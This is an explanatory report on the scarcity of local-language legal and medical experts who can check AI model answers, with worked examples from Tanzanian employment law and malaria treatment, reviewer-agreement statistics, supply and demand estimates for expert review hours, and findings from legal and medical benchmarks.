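# The supply of local-language, legal and medical experts for AI oversight

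## What checking an AI answer requires outside English

Oversight of an AI model means that people, or tools those people have validated, judge its outputs in order to train, test or correct it. For a large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text to write answers to questions, much of this work is reading an answer and deciding whether it is right. Developers now claim coverage of hundreds of languages, sometimes thousands, but Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) observe in *ABAQUS*, an index of each language's digital resources, that the gap between claimed and actual ability remains largely unmeasured. People ask these models about the law that binds them and the medicines their clinic stocks. Judging the answers requires a local expert, someone who knows the language, has the professional knowledge and is current on local rules or practice.

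### A dismissal in Tanzania

Suppose a woman in Dar es Salaam loses her job and asks a chatbot, in Swahili, how long she has to challenge the dismissal. Tanzanian workers take such disputes to a public body, the Commission for Mediation and Arbitration. Under the rule the High Court of Tanzania quoted in *Thomas D. Sabai v TAMICO* (2022), a dispute about the fairness of a termination must reach the commission within thirty days of the termination or of the employer's final decision, and other employment disputes must reach it within sixty.

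Suppose a woman in Dar es Salaam asks a chatbot how long she has to bring an employment claim, and it replies in faultless Swahili that she has three years. That is correct under current law in Kenya, where many people also speak Swahili. Kenyan courts apply the limit strictly; in *Dzombo v Kenya Power & Lighting Company Limited* (2026), Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court threw out a technician's claim filed within a week after the deadline. A Kenyan employment lawyer could approve the chatbot's answer in good faith. But in Tanzania, the woman would need special permission to bring her claim after about a month.

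Knowing the right country's rule is also not enough to check an answer, because it takes a lawyer to know how the courts apply it. An answer might give thirty days and add that weekends do not count, and a Tanzanian reading the rule would see nothing wrong, since it gives only "thirty days". *Court rules in favour of Employers in unfair termination cases* (2020), by the law firm FB Attorneys, reports that the High Court once counted that way and the Court of Appeal corrected it. Weekends count, the first day does not, and the last day is excluded only if it falls on a weekend or public holiday. The *Sabai* case involved a similar mistake. The applicant, general secretary of a trade union, wanted unpaid salary and allowances, and he counted his sixty days from the expiry of his last demand letter. The court held that time ran from when each dispute arose, regardless of his letters. Neither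 the commission nor the other side had noticed the problem, and the judge raised it unprompted.

The lawyer's knowledge must also be current. If the woman then asks what compensation she could win, a lawyer relying on the law before 2025 would say at least twelve months' pay. Under amendments that Clyde & Co summarised in *Key changes to Tanzania's Employment and Labour Relations Act* (2025), an employer whose only fault lay in the procedure now owes between six and twelve months' pay. A Tanzanian lawyer who left practice in 2024 would know the language and have the right legal training, but would still approve a wrong answer. That lawyer would still be right about some of the amended rules. For example, the amendments set a thirty-day limit on moving to arbitration after mediation fails, but judges had already read that limit into the older law, as shown by a judgment on TanzLII, an online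 library of Tanzanian law.

The judgments above are in English, but the Government of Tanzania issued the commission's fee rules, *Kanuni za Ada za Tume ya Usuluhishi na Uamuzi za Mwaka, 2025* (2025), in Swahili. The commission's Swahili name uses *uamuzi* for arbitration, but in everyday speech the word means a decision. A lawyer who reads an AI answer only in English translation may not be able to tell whether the original told the user to go to arbitration or to wait for somebody's decision.

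Checking medical answers also requires current, local knowledge. Until November 2022, the World Health Organization recommended quinine for uncomplicated malaria in the first three months of pregnancy. It then switched to artemether-lumefantrine, a combination drug it had not recommended earlier because safety data were lacking. Quinine is hard to tolerate and must be taken three times a day for seven days, according to *Defining safety parameters for first-trimester malaria treatment trials*, so an answer that still puts it first makes treatment harder for the patient. The reviewer has to know about the change, what the national guideline recommends, and what pharmacies carry. Working in health care in the relevant country doesn't guarantee that knowledge. *Healthcare provider and drug dispenser knowledge and adherence to guidelines* cites earlier Kenyan research in which staff at drug outlets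 showed a poor grasp of the national malaria guidelines. The current advice may also change, because resistance to lumefantrine has begun to appear in East Africa.

### Where expert judgment enters

Developers need this kind of judgment at several points in a model's life, and the three-year answer could slip through at any of them.

Early in training, people write example answers for the model to imitate. For smaller languages, most of these examples are translations. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft project that built models for Māori and for Chichewa, which is spoken in Malawi. The project used native-language examples where they existed and translated the rest from languages with more examples. A translated example about being dismissed from a job reflects the employment law of the place where its writer lived.

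The next stage is preference training, in which people compare two answers and record the better one. A fluent Swahili speaker with no legal training, shown the thirty-day and three-year answers, may well choose the one that reads better. Developers often use such comparisons to build a reward model, which scores further answers automatically, so one uninformed choice affects many answers that no person reads. For open-ended questions, they may instead use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A Tanzanian lawyer writing a rubric for this question would give credit for the thirty days and for naming the commission, and would deduct heavily for any longer period. If the lawyer forgets the point about weekends, everyone who grades from that rubric will miss it too.

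A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a way of scoring the answers, and experts must confirm that its answer key is right. Translation does not confirm this, and a test for another country also needs localisation, which replaces the original institutions, drugs and laws with local ones. The translation itself can also contain errors. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (Marivate, 2026) describes how researchers had to correct a widely used translation test set for four African languages. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.) Answer keys also go out of date, and the key for a Tanzanian compensation question from 2024 may now be wrong.

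Before release, safety testers try to provoke harmful output, and somebody has to recognise a dangerous dose or a veiled threat in the language being tested. After release, somebody has to read complaints and samples of real conversations, and notice when a new statute has made previously correct answers wrong. Marivate notes that poorly paid workers in Africa and elsewhere already do much of the labelling used in the safety training of global models. The workers in Africa do not necessarily judge answers in African languages or under African law.

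### Correlation and kappa

The usual way to find out whether a cheaper reviewer can replace an expert is to have both grade the same answers and compare their grades. In the invented example below, a Tanzanian employment lawyer and a bilingual generalist, who is fluent in Swahili and English but has no legal training, each mark the same 100 Swahili answers as right or wrong.

| | Lawyer: right | Lawyer: wrong | Total |
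|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist: right | 75 | 15 | 90 |
| Generalist: wrong | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers out of 100, which sounds respectable. But both approve most of what they see, so they would often agree by luck. If the generalist approved 90% of answers at random and the lawyer 80%, both would approve 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% and both would reject 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, for a chance agreement of 74%. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room the two graders fill:

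kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.23

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The low kappa is consistent with the most important result in the table, that the generalist accepted 15 of the 20 answers the lawyer rejected.

Correlation, unlike kappa, measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no such tendency. If right is scored as 1 and wrong as 0, the correlation in the table is 0.25, close to the kappa. But the two can differ widely. If a lawyer scores three answers 1, 2 and 3 and a second grader scores them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1 even though they never give the same score, and kappa is slightly below zero. A high correlation therefore shows that a grader can rank answers, but not whether that grader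 passes bad ones.

Massoud and Ahmadi find a rank correlation of 0.67 between how many benchmarks include a language and how well models do at reading comprehension in it. They find a weaker correlation, 0.46, between a language's number of speakers and its overall resource score. Languages with more speakers tend to score higher, but there are many exceptions.

Neither statistic measures whether the graders are right. Two Kenyan lawyers marking the Tanzanian question could agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, and both be wrong.

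### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data, however many people speak it. Labelled data is material that people have marked with the information a system should learn, such as a translation or a category. The best-known classification is in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, where Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes. They measured each language's unlabelled text by its Wikipedia pages and counted its labelled datasets in two large catalogues.

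| Class | Name | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Fijian, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Hopefuls | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Underdogs | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Winners | English, Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion |

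Swahili is in class 2. Afrikaans is the only African language as high as class 3, according to *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025).

The classes date from April 2020, before the current generation of models, and researchers still use them. *MLAIRE* (2026), a protocol for testing multilingual search, treats classes 0 to 2 as low-resource, class 3 as medium-resource, and classes 4 and 5 as high-resource. Zamir and colleagues think the scheme is out of date because the amount of web text in many languages has changed so much. They propose four tiers based on each language's word count in a large, cleaned collection of web text. Languages with 5 million to 2 billion words are "low-resource", and those with fewer than 5 million are "extreme-low".

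Massoud and Ahmadi compared the old classes with their own index and found the order largely intact. When two languages are in different classes, the one in the higher class also has the higher score 96% of the time. But scores vary widely within a class, from 0 to 60 out of 100 in Class 0 alone, so the label is a poor guide to any one language in it. Researchers use the term "low-resource" even more loosely. Massoud and Ahmadi found it, or a similar term, applied to 1,073 languages, with anywhere from a few hundred speakers to more than a billion.

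A more serious limit for oversight is that these schemes count text, datasets and software but not people. Swahili's place in class 2 doesn't show how many employment lawyers could check an answer in Swahili. Massoud and Ahmadi's benchmark figures come closest to measuring the capacity for oversight, because nobody can verify a developer's claims by the standard route in a language that no benchmark covers. Of the 8,168 languages in their index, 210 appear in at least one of the nine multilingual benchmarks they consulted. The true number is higher because they left out benchmarks devoted to a single language family, though hardly by enough to change the overall picture.

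### The annotation scarcity paradox

Vukosi Marivate, a computer scientist at the University of Pretoria, describes the shortage of human judges as an "annotation scarcity paradox", the friction that arises when the technical capacity to build and scale models grows faster than the human capacity to evaluate them. By human capacity, Marivate means available annotators (people who label or grade data), deep knowledge of the language, and the participation of its speakers, with some say over whose knowledge counts.

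Marivate argues from the field's history that each advance in what models can produce raises the skill needed to evaluate them, but the supply of skilled people does not grow with it. Between 2014 and 2018, small teams built the first datasets for many languages, sometimes with a single annotator per language, and reported agreement between annotators inconsistently. Researchers hoped that what a model learned in English would carry over to other languages and make up for the shortage of annotators. From 2019 to 2022, benchmarks multiplied and leaderboard scores became the main evidence of progress, while a small pool of multilingual academics did much of the annotation. Since 2023, models have written free-form answers, and the automatic measures that served as a rough check on earlier systems are no longer enough. Somebody has to judge whether an answer is accurate, safe and fitting, which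 takes more than literacy in the language. Marivate considers ways around the shortage, including using AI models as judges, but warns that these models also lack training data in these languages.

Of Africa's 2,144 languages, at least 150 have some form of speech recognition, 64 appear in a major benchmark and 20 are supported by a regional language model. These are separate counts, so a language can have a model without appearing in the benchmark. Coverage is similarly low in other regions. Marivate reports that a large South-East Asian data project covers 36 of about 1,300 indigenous languages, and that indigenous benchmarks in the Americas cover fewer than 25 of over 1,000.

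Marivate's paper is a narrative review, so he chose representative works and did not search the literature exhaustively. He draws mainly on African experience, including his own as a member of the research community he describes, and he expects the pattern to hold elsewhere but does not claim to have shown it. The counts establish that tests and tools are scarce. The scarcity of evaluators is a plausible inference from those counts, the studies he cites and practice, but he offers no headcount. He focuses on knowledge of language and culture, but the woman in Dar es Salaam needs a reviewer who also knows current Tanzanian employment law, which can only make the pool smaller.

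## How many qualified reviewers exist and how many are needed

Professional registers list doctors and lawyers, but they rarely show which languages those people write or whether they would be willing to grade a chatbot's answers. The number of qualified reviewers therefore has to be estimated by starting with the register total and narrowing it by language and willingness.

### Estimating the supply

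The hours of expert review available in a year are a product of five numbers:

hours available = licensed practitioners in the jurisdiction × share who work in the language in writing × share in the right specialty × share willing and reachable × hours each can give in a year

Each share applies to the people who remain after the previous step, which matters because the shares are related. For example, a doctor who specialised abroad may be less used to writing about medicine in a local language than a general doctor who never left.

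The first number is usually the easiest to find. In Iceland, for instance, attorneys must by law belong to the Icelandic Bar Association, so its membership list covers the whole profession. There is seldom direct evidence for the middle three.

Malawi, a low-income country where Chichewa is the most widely spoken language, has 0.8 doctors per 10,000 people, according to a 2026 World Health Organization (WHO) report covered in The Nation's *Critical staff shortages hit health sector*. With a population of about 22 million, it has roughly 1,760 doctors. A developer might want obstetricians to check answers in Chichewa about malaria drugs in early pregnancy. *Roles of medical, nursing and clinical specialists in selected African health systems* reports that specialists make up 38% of doctors in Kenya, 33% in South Africa, 25% in Uganda and 11% in Nigeria, and that 19% of Kenya's specialists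 work in obstetrics and gynaecology. If 25% of doctors were specialists, as in Uganda, and 19% of those specialists worked in obstetrics and gynaecology, as in Kenya, specialists in that field would make up 4.75% of all doctors.

New Zealand is an example of a small legal jurisdiction. It had 17,504 lawyers with a practising certificate in June 2025 and provisionally more than 18,000 in 2026, according to The Lawyer Mag's *NZ now has more than 18,000 lawyers*. Most of them work in English, but people can also ask a chatbot questions in Māori, one of the languages for which Microsoft's BYOL project built a model.

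| | Obstetrics in Malawi, answers in Chichewa | Employment law in New Zealand, answers in Māori |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed practitioners | 1,760 | 18,000 |
| Work in the language in writing | 50% (assumed) | 2% (assumed) |
| In the right specialty | 4.75% (from Uganda and Kenya) | 10% (assumed) |
| Willing and reachable | 10% (assumed) | 10% (assumed) |
| Reviewers | about 4 | about 4 |
| Hours each per year | 100 (assumed) | 100 (assumed) |
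| Hours available per year | about 420 | about 360 |

New Zealand has ten times as many lawyers as Malawi has doctors, but it still ends up with about four reviewers because the language requirement removes nearly all of the difference. For answers in English, the same assumptions would give 180 employment lawyers and 18,000 hours.

These results are rough. Halving both the language and willingness shares assumed for Malawi would leave one obstetrician, and doubling both would give about 17. The 25% specialist share is also borrowed. *Arming half-baked people with weapons!* cites a 2020 count of active licences in Uganda that gives a similar share, with 1,300 specialists among 4,424 doctors and dentists, or 29%. Malawi's share could well be lower, and with Nigeria's 11% the estimate falls below two people. But many questions about malaria in pregnancy don't need an obstetrician. If any doctor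 will do, the estimate rises to 88. Including clinical officers, who train for less time than doctors and provide much of Malawi's care, would raise it further.

A licence doesn't guarantee good judgment either. WHO's *Africa’s health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* (2026) reports that health workers in its African region correctly diagnose about 62% of cases and give appropriate treatment in only 40% of those. That would mean about a quarter of cases get both. The figures cover health workers in general, and some of the treatment failures may come from drug shortages, which wouldn't affect a reviewer's ability to grade answers. Even so, a developer would need to test its reviewers before relying on them, and some would fail.

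### Estimating the demand

The hours needed can be worked out in the same way:

hours needed per year = test items × reviewers per item × hours per reviewer per item × areas covered × times the set is renewed each year

If only part of the set needs replacing in a given year, the last number is a fraction.

The most useful estimate for law comes from *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026), which argues that tests should check whether valid, applicable legal authority supports each claim in an answer. *Position* proposes a first test of 250 prompts in a narrow field, such as federal appeal deadlines in the United States. Each prompt comes with three sample answers, and the whole set contains 1,500 to 3,000 pairs of a legal claim and the authority offered for it. A first annotator takes 10 to 20 minutes per prompt to draft the claims and source links, and legal review adds 20 to 40 minutes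 for difficult items. At 30 to 60 minutes per prompt, the test would take 125 to 250 expert hours.

Ten areas of law would then take 1,250 to 2,500 hours per jurisdiction. If a full-time lawyer works about 1,700 hours a year, that is a year's work for one or two lawyers.

The estimate could be too high because it treats every prompt as difficult and counts all drafting as expert time, although somebody with less training might do some of it. Legal review alone comes to between 83 and 167 hours. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out the time needed to collect the sources and write the annotation guide. It allows about five minutes for each pair of claim and authority, which is quick if the reviewer has to look up how courts have read a statute. Taranukhin and Shwartz based their timings on a small pilot and warn that hard items may take longer. Having a second lawyer repeat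 every legal review would raise the total to between 208 and 417 hours per area. Employment law is also a much wider area than appeal deadlines, so 250 prompts would cover it thinly.

Lawyers can review faster if they check fewer things. LegalHalBench, a benchmark of 1,988 questions on Chinese law, took more than 200 hours of professional review, or a little over six minutes per question. It checks whether the statutes an answer cites are real and relevant and whether its legal claims are true. It doesn't require reviewers to record which date, court and stage of the case each claim applies to.

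Items also need updating when the law changes. Taranukhin and Shwartz would keep the old item as a test of the earlier law and write a new one. If a fifth of the items needed replacing each year, ten areas would take another 250 to 500 hours annually. An amendment like Tanzania's in 2025 could require many replacements in one area at once.

Grading new models may take more reviewer time than keeping the questions current. The original budget covers three answers per prompt, or about 10 to 20 minutes per answer, so grading one new model's answers to 250 prompts would take 42 to 83 hours. A jurisdiction checking four models a year across ten areas would need roughly 1,700 to 3,300 hours, more than building the test took. New Zealand's four hypothetical reviewers could build the employment test in Māori within a year and then grade between one and five models before their 360 hours ran out.

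Medical tests can be smaller. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) took 30 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, and extended them to French, Japanese, Korean, Swahili and Yoruba. For each added language, two medical experts proficient in it independently scored the answers of two models. This made 120 scores per language, or 20 hours of work if each score took ten minutes. Another AI model scored the English answers, which received lower marks than the answers in any other language. The experts and the AI model may have marked to different standards, so the scores do not show that the models are worse at medicine in English. Thirty items are also too few to draw many conclusions about any one specialty.

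A small group of reviewers could still handle a larger medical test. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations in 26 specialties, an average of 192 per specialty. If two reviewers each spent ten minutes on every one of 192 answers, the review would take 64 hours per model, or about 16 hours for each of Malawi's four hypothetical obstetricians.

The worldwide totals are also modest. If each of the 193 member states of the United Nations had a legal test in ten areas, building them all would take between 240,000 and 480,000 hours, or about 140 to 280 lawyers working full-time for a year. At an assumed $100 an hour, 480,000 hours would cost $48 million. Federal countries would need more because much of their law differs from state to state, and so would countries where people ask about the same law in several languages. But even several times that number of lawyers would be a tiny part of the profession.

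### Three kinds of scarcity

The main obstacle to testing is therefore local shortages of experts, rather than a worldwide lack of lawyers and doctors. These shortages have different causes. Some places have no suitable experts. In others, the experts are fully occupied, or they have time but nobody recruits them.

*Challenges to fracture service availability and readiness*, a national survey of health facilities in The Gambia, counted 427 doctors, including 25 general surgeons and 23 anaesthetists, but no rheumatologists (specialists in arthritis and related diseases). A developer who wanted a Gambian rheumatologist to check an answer in Mandinka could not hire one this year. University programmes that train doctors as specialists take two to six years in the African countries covered by *Roles of medical, nursing and clinical specialists in selected African health systems*. Until a Gambian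 rheumatologist is trained, the developer would have to pair a rheumatologist from elsewhere with a Gambian doctor who knows what local clinics can offer.

Malawi has most of the relevant experts, but they are busy treating patients. The Nation reports that each health worker serves 1,495 people, against a recommended 204, and that 37% of posts for medical officers are vacant. The medical school now produces 120 doctors a year, up from 12 when it began, so the supply is growing from a very low base. Higher fees would attract reviewers, but partly by drawing them away from patients. The 420 hours in the estimate above are only a quarter of one doctor's working year, but the country has perhaps 84 obstetricians.

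Even Malawi has some doctors with time to spare. In a passage on unemployment, The Nation cites a coalition of health workers' groups whose figures include about 50 doctors and 3,000 nurses. If these people are out of work, the vacancies persist because the government can't afford to fill them; the president of the doctors' society blames a cap on the wage bill. Fifty doctors working full time could provide 85,000 hours a year, far more than any test would need, although few of them are likely to be specialists.

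This third situation, in which trained people are available but nobody recruits them, is common in Africa. WHO estimates that 943,000 trained health workers in its African region were unemployed in 2024, even though the region had only 46% of the health workers it needed. That total covers every health occupation, so doctors may be a small part of it. People who have never held a post may also know little about current practice. But an unemployed Ghanaian nurse could judge many answers in Twi about wound care or breastfeeding, and hiring her would not reduce the number of staff caring for patients.

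Türkiye is the clearest example of a large supply of lawyers who work in a language other than English. It had 143,330 lawyers at the end of 2020 and added 63,348 in the next five years, according to Daily Sabah's *Lawyer numbers in Türkiye increase by more than 40% since 2020*. If nearly all of them write Turkish and the other assumptions used for New Zealand hold, about 2,000 employment lawyers could together provide some 200,000 hours a year, so a shortage would not explain why a developer had none on its panel. For an answer in Kurdish about the same law, the language requirement would again rule out most of the candidates.

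### How OpenAI staffs its expert panels

Even a large panel of experts can be spread thinly. For HealthBench, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, recruited 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. They cover 49 languages and 26 medical specialties, according to a Stanford researcher quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. That is an average of about five physicians per language and ten per specialty.

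A reviewer needs both the right language and the right specialty, and 49 languages and 26 specialties make 1,274 combinations. If each physician had one specialty and one language, the panel's 262 physicians could cover at most 21% of these. Many physicians speak more than one language, but even if each spoke three, at least 38% of the combinations would have no reviewer. Covering them all would require about five languages per physician, with the physicians spread evenly across the combinations. The real distribution is probably far from even. *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI* (Becker's) lists panel members who work at hospitals in Pittsburgh, Boston and Rochester. Physicians who "have practised in" a country may also no longer work there, and a question about this year's malaria guideline requires someone who does.

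It is also unclear how much of the panel's work was in languages other than English. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, describes HealthBench as written in English for a global audience, with no coverage of China's guidelines, and notes that HealthBench's creators did not report how many conversations are in each language. China has enough doctors and AI researchers to build its own test, and *ClinConsensus* provides one based on Chinese clinical practice, with 2,500 cases and 30 grading criteria for each.

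OpenAI also uses physicians to help train its models, which takes far more of their time than a test does. OpenAI (2026) said in January that a network of more than 260 licensed physicians had reviewed over 600,000 model outputs in two years, and that their feedback had shaped the training of its models. A spokesperson told Becker’s that many of them had also worked on HealthBench. At about 2,300 outputs per physician and an assumed five minutes per output, the average physician gave roughly 100 hours a year, the same figure assumed above for Malawi and New Zealand. The whole network gave about 25,000 hours a year.

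Matching that effort in Chichewa would take 250 doctors, one in seven of Malawi's doctors. Under the earlier assumptions, only 88 doctors of any specialty would be available. So a country like Malawi could probably supply enough reviewers to test a model in its own language, but not enough to give the model as much expert feedback as OpenAI's models have received overall.

The network has since done more work, but OpenAI has not announced that it covers more countries. By the launch of ChatGPT for Clinicians later in 2026, the number of reviewed responses had passed 700,000, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*. The free version of that product was open only to verified clinicians in the United States. HealthBench Professional, the benchmark released with it, took a lot of work for a small test. According to slides by Onyeije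 (2026), 190 physicians from 50 countries contributed, at least three of them judged each example, and 15,079 candidates were narrowed to 525 tasks. More recently, Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* put the network at hundreds of physicians, still in 60 countries, which leaves more than 130 countries with no physician in it.

OpenAI's other panel is almost the same size but focuses on one country. *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents a benchmark of 2,278 questions about Indian culture and everyday life. The 261 experts who wrote and reviewed the questions all have native-level command of the language they worked in. They also wrote the rubrics and ideal answers, and an AI model does the grading. The questions cover 10 subjects in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English.

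That makes about 22 experts per language, four times the HealthBench average. Dividing again by subject leaves about two experts and 19 questions for each combination of language and subject. Two experts can check each other's work, but there is no third to settle a disagreement. The experts wrote more questions than the final set contains, because OpenAI kept only those that most of its strongest models had failed.

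IndQA has no medical questions. Its closest subject to professional advice is "Law & Ethics", which would have about 26 experts across all 12 languages if OpenAI divided its experts evenly among subjects. Those experts are not necessarily lawyers. OpenAI describes the panel as journalists, linguists, scholars, artists and industry practitioners, and its ten examples include a screenwriter, a composer and a chess grandmaster, but nobody from the legal profession.

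OpenAI says it started with India because the country has about a billion people who don't mainly use English and is ChatGPT's second-largest market. Even there, the benchmark covers 10 of the 22 official languages. It omits Urdu, which has some 50 million speakers in India, including many lawyers and doctors a developer could hire.

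## Reviewing answers about national law

A developer with only four qualified lawyers can't ask them to check everything. Some checks on a legal answer need only time and a good library, so a lawyer from another country could do them. Others require knowing how the local courts behave. Taranukhin and Shwartz offer a useful way to distinguish the two kinds.

### Legal warrant

They propose that reviewers test each important claim for legal warrant, meaning that the law really does license the claim. The authority offered for it, such as a statute or a judgment, must meet five conditions:

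- It exists.
- It supports the claim.
- It applies in the jurisdiction and to the situation.
- It is current on the relevant date.
- It has the legal status that the answer gives it.

Suppose somebody loses a civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks a chatbot whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. The chatbot says yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule is real and current, and it sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A user who asked on day 40 and believed the chatbot would abandon an appeal they could still file.

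A foreign lawyer reviewing an answer could easily miss an exception to the law it cites. A Kenyan employment lawyer who reads Swahili might know, for example, that the user is in Tanzania. If the cited statute or judgment is online, she can check whether it exists, is Tanzanian and supports the claim. It is harder for her to tell whether it applies to this particular worker, because the exception may be in a provision that the answer never mentions.

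The foreign lawyer's check that the law is current is only as reliable as her copy of the statute, and she has to know that an amendment might exist before she looks for it. Checking whether a ruling is still good law is even harder. If she found the old High Court ruling that excluded weekends from the thirty days, she would need to know that the Court of Appeal had since corrected it. In general, a foreign lawyer can find faults in the authorities an answer cites but is much less likely to notice missing ones.

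Taranukhin and Shwartz also want reviewers to judge whether the model should have answered at all. If a tenant asks how long she has to sue over a broken heater and doesn't say where she lives, the model should explain the usual steps and ask for her location. To try out their method, they wrote three answers to each of six legal questions. One answer stated the default rule, one refused to help, and one gave only what the law supported. All the sources were real and on topic, but five of the six default answers failed. All six refusals also failed, because they withheld information that was safe to give. Taranukhin and Shwartz chose the questions to expose such errors, so these results don't show how often real models make them.

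### Statutes, precedents and schools of law

Lawyers from different traditions also reason differently. In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, lawyers often argue by comparing a case with earlier ones, while lawyers in civil-law systems usually start from a written code. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German law, describes the four steps that German law students learn for applying a statute to facts.

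An inheritance question from Taiwan, whose law has strong German influences, illustrates the steps. It comes from *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built largely from Taiwan's state examinations. A widowed parent gives one son NT$1.5 million to study abroad and the other NT$1.5 million to open a business, then dies leaving NT$3 million in cash. How much does the son who studied abroad receive?

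1. *Obersatz*, the rule to test: each son gets half the estate, and Article 1173 of the Civil Code adds certain earlier gifts to the estate before the division.
2. *Definition*, the meaning of the rule's terms: money for starting a business counts as such a gift, but money for studies does not.
3. *Subsumtion*, matching the facts to those terms: only the business money goes back in, which makes the estate NT$4.5 million.
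4. *Ergebnis*, the result: each share is NT$2.25 million, and the son who studied abroad receives all of his in cash.

All 13 models that Chen and colleagues tested got this question wrong. Eleven chose NT$1.5 million, which would be correct if both gifts counted as advances on the inheritance or if neither did. The remaining two chose NT$0.75 million, the other son's share. A foreign lawyer might well approve NT$1.5 million, since an equal split of the cash looks fair and spotting the mistake requires knowing how Taiwanese law defines an advance.

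The four steps make it easier for a reviewer to notice when one is missing. But an answer can include all four and still start from the wrong rule. Nagl and colleagues found many German case solutions that were well structured but based on the wrong legal provisions. Most of these came from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for others to run.

Legal sources also carry different force in different systems. An appeal court's ruling may bind lower courts in a common-law country, while a civil-law system may give weight to a consistent line of decisions or to a scholarly commentary. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore say that each jurisdiction needs its own guide to the force of each source, and writing one is a job for local lawyers.

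A question in Islamic law can have several valid answers because the schools of jurisprudence apply different methods to the same texts. A reviewer must therefore know which school the user follows. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 718 questions drawn from 38 legal texts in seven schools. The best model, GPT-5, answered 67.65% correctly.

Some questions contained a false premise. One asked for the eight conditions that Abu Hanifa, founder of the Hanafi school, said a contract for advance payment must state. He required six, but Llama 4 Maverick listed eight. Six of the nine models accepted more than 40% of such premises. A reviewer trained in another school might not know the right number either. In an earlier test that Elmahjub and colleagues cite, GPT-4o scored 56% on Hanafi rulings and 37% on Maliki rulings. Both tests measure knowledge of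 Islamic jurisprudence, but a modern family court may also have to apply state legislation.

Customary law comes from a community's practice and is often unwritten. A foreign lawyer then has no text to look up, and whether a rule exists at all depends on what the community or the courts recognise. There is little evidence on how models handle custom. Elmahjub and colleagues mention MizanQA, a set of about 1,700 multiple-choice questions from Moroccan legal examinations that combines Maliki jurisprudence with French-influenced civil law and some custom. Such questions can only cover customs that examiners have recorded.

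### Which country's law a model assumes

Before a model can answer a question about national law, it has to assume a country. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) examines what models do when the user doesn't name one. Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts with no clues to the country, on subjects such as unemployment insurance and protection against discrimination. They gave each prompt in English and in Mandarin Chinese to seven models, four American and three Chinese.

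The researchers gave each model the prompts under three conditions: with no added instructions, with instructions to be helpful, direct and concise, and with instructions to give a single best answer. This produced 2,520 responses, and a bilingual annotator labelled each with the country whose rules it mainly used. A second person labelled 150 of them again, and agreement between the two had a kappa of 0.78.

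When forced to give one answer, the models used US rules in 74.5% of English responses and Chinese rules in 53.3% of Chinese ones. Most of the other Chinese responses kept to general principles. With no added instructions, the models used US rules in only about 24% of English responses, but still used Chinese rules in about 51% of Chinese ones. All seven models tended to use US law in English and Chinese law in Chinese. This included the Chinese models, which mostly used US law when forced to give one answer in English.

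Wang and Suresh don't claim that language alone causes this. The translated prompts may differ slightly in meaning, and companies may give their models hidden instructions about location. The prompts also contain less detail than real questions, in which people often mention where they live. The study covers only two languages, so we can't tell from it how often a model would answer a Tanzanian's Swahili question with Kenyan law.

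Reviewers need to know where the user is. If a Mandarin speaker in Toronto received an account of Chinese unemployment insurance, anyone there would notice that it named a Chinese agency. A reviewer who saw the answer but not the user's location could not tell that it described the wrong country's system.

### Separating place from language

Language can affect which country's law a model uses, but models also answer more accurately about some countries' laws than others. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) measured this difference by keeping the language the same and changing only the city.

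Researchers collected 100 problems from a legal-advice forum on Reddit, covering housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic. They removed terms that pointed to a particular place, then asked three models to name and summarise a relevant law for each problem as if it had arisen in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. Two lawyers then found the law online and compared it with the summary.

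| | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error in the summary or reference | 45% | 55% | 61% |
| Major error | 24% | 37% | 46% |

The models date from late 2024, so the rates are out of date. The differences between cities matter more, because all three use English. In the Sydney results, 39% of summaries of the Fair Work Act, which applies throughout Australia, contained errors. The models cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales 32 times, and every one of those responses had an error. Curran and colleagues couldn't inspect the training data, but they suggest that models have seen less text about the laws of smaller jurisdictions.

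Other explanations are possible. Much of California's law is in a few large codes, and the models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles but 78 for London. Some of the original posts also mentioned American institutions, so the problems may suit American law better.

The study is also a useful trial of foreign reviewers. Its authors work in Melbourne, but the two lawyers among them checked summaries of Californian and English law and agreed with each other reasonably well (kappa of 0.66). They could do this because they were comparing a summary with a text. They did not directly assess whether the model had answered the user's question correctly, which would have required knowing what else in Californian or English law might apply.

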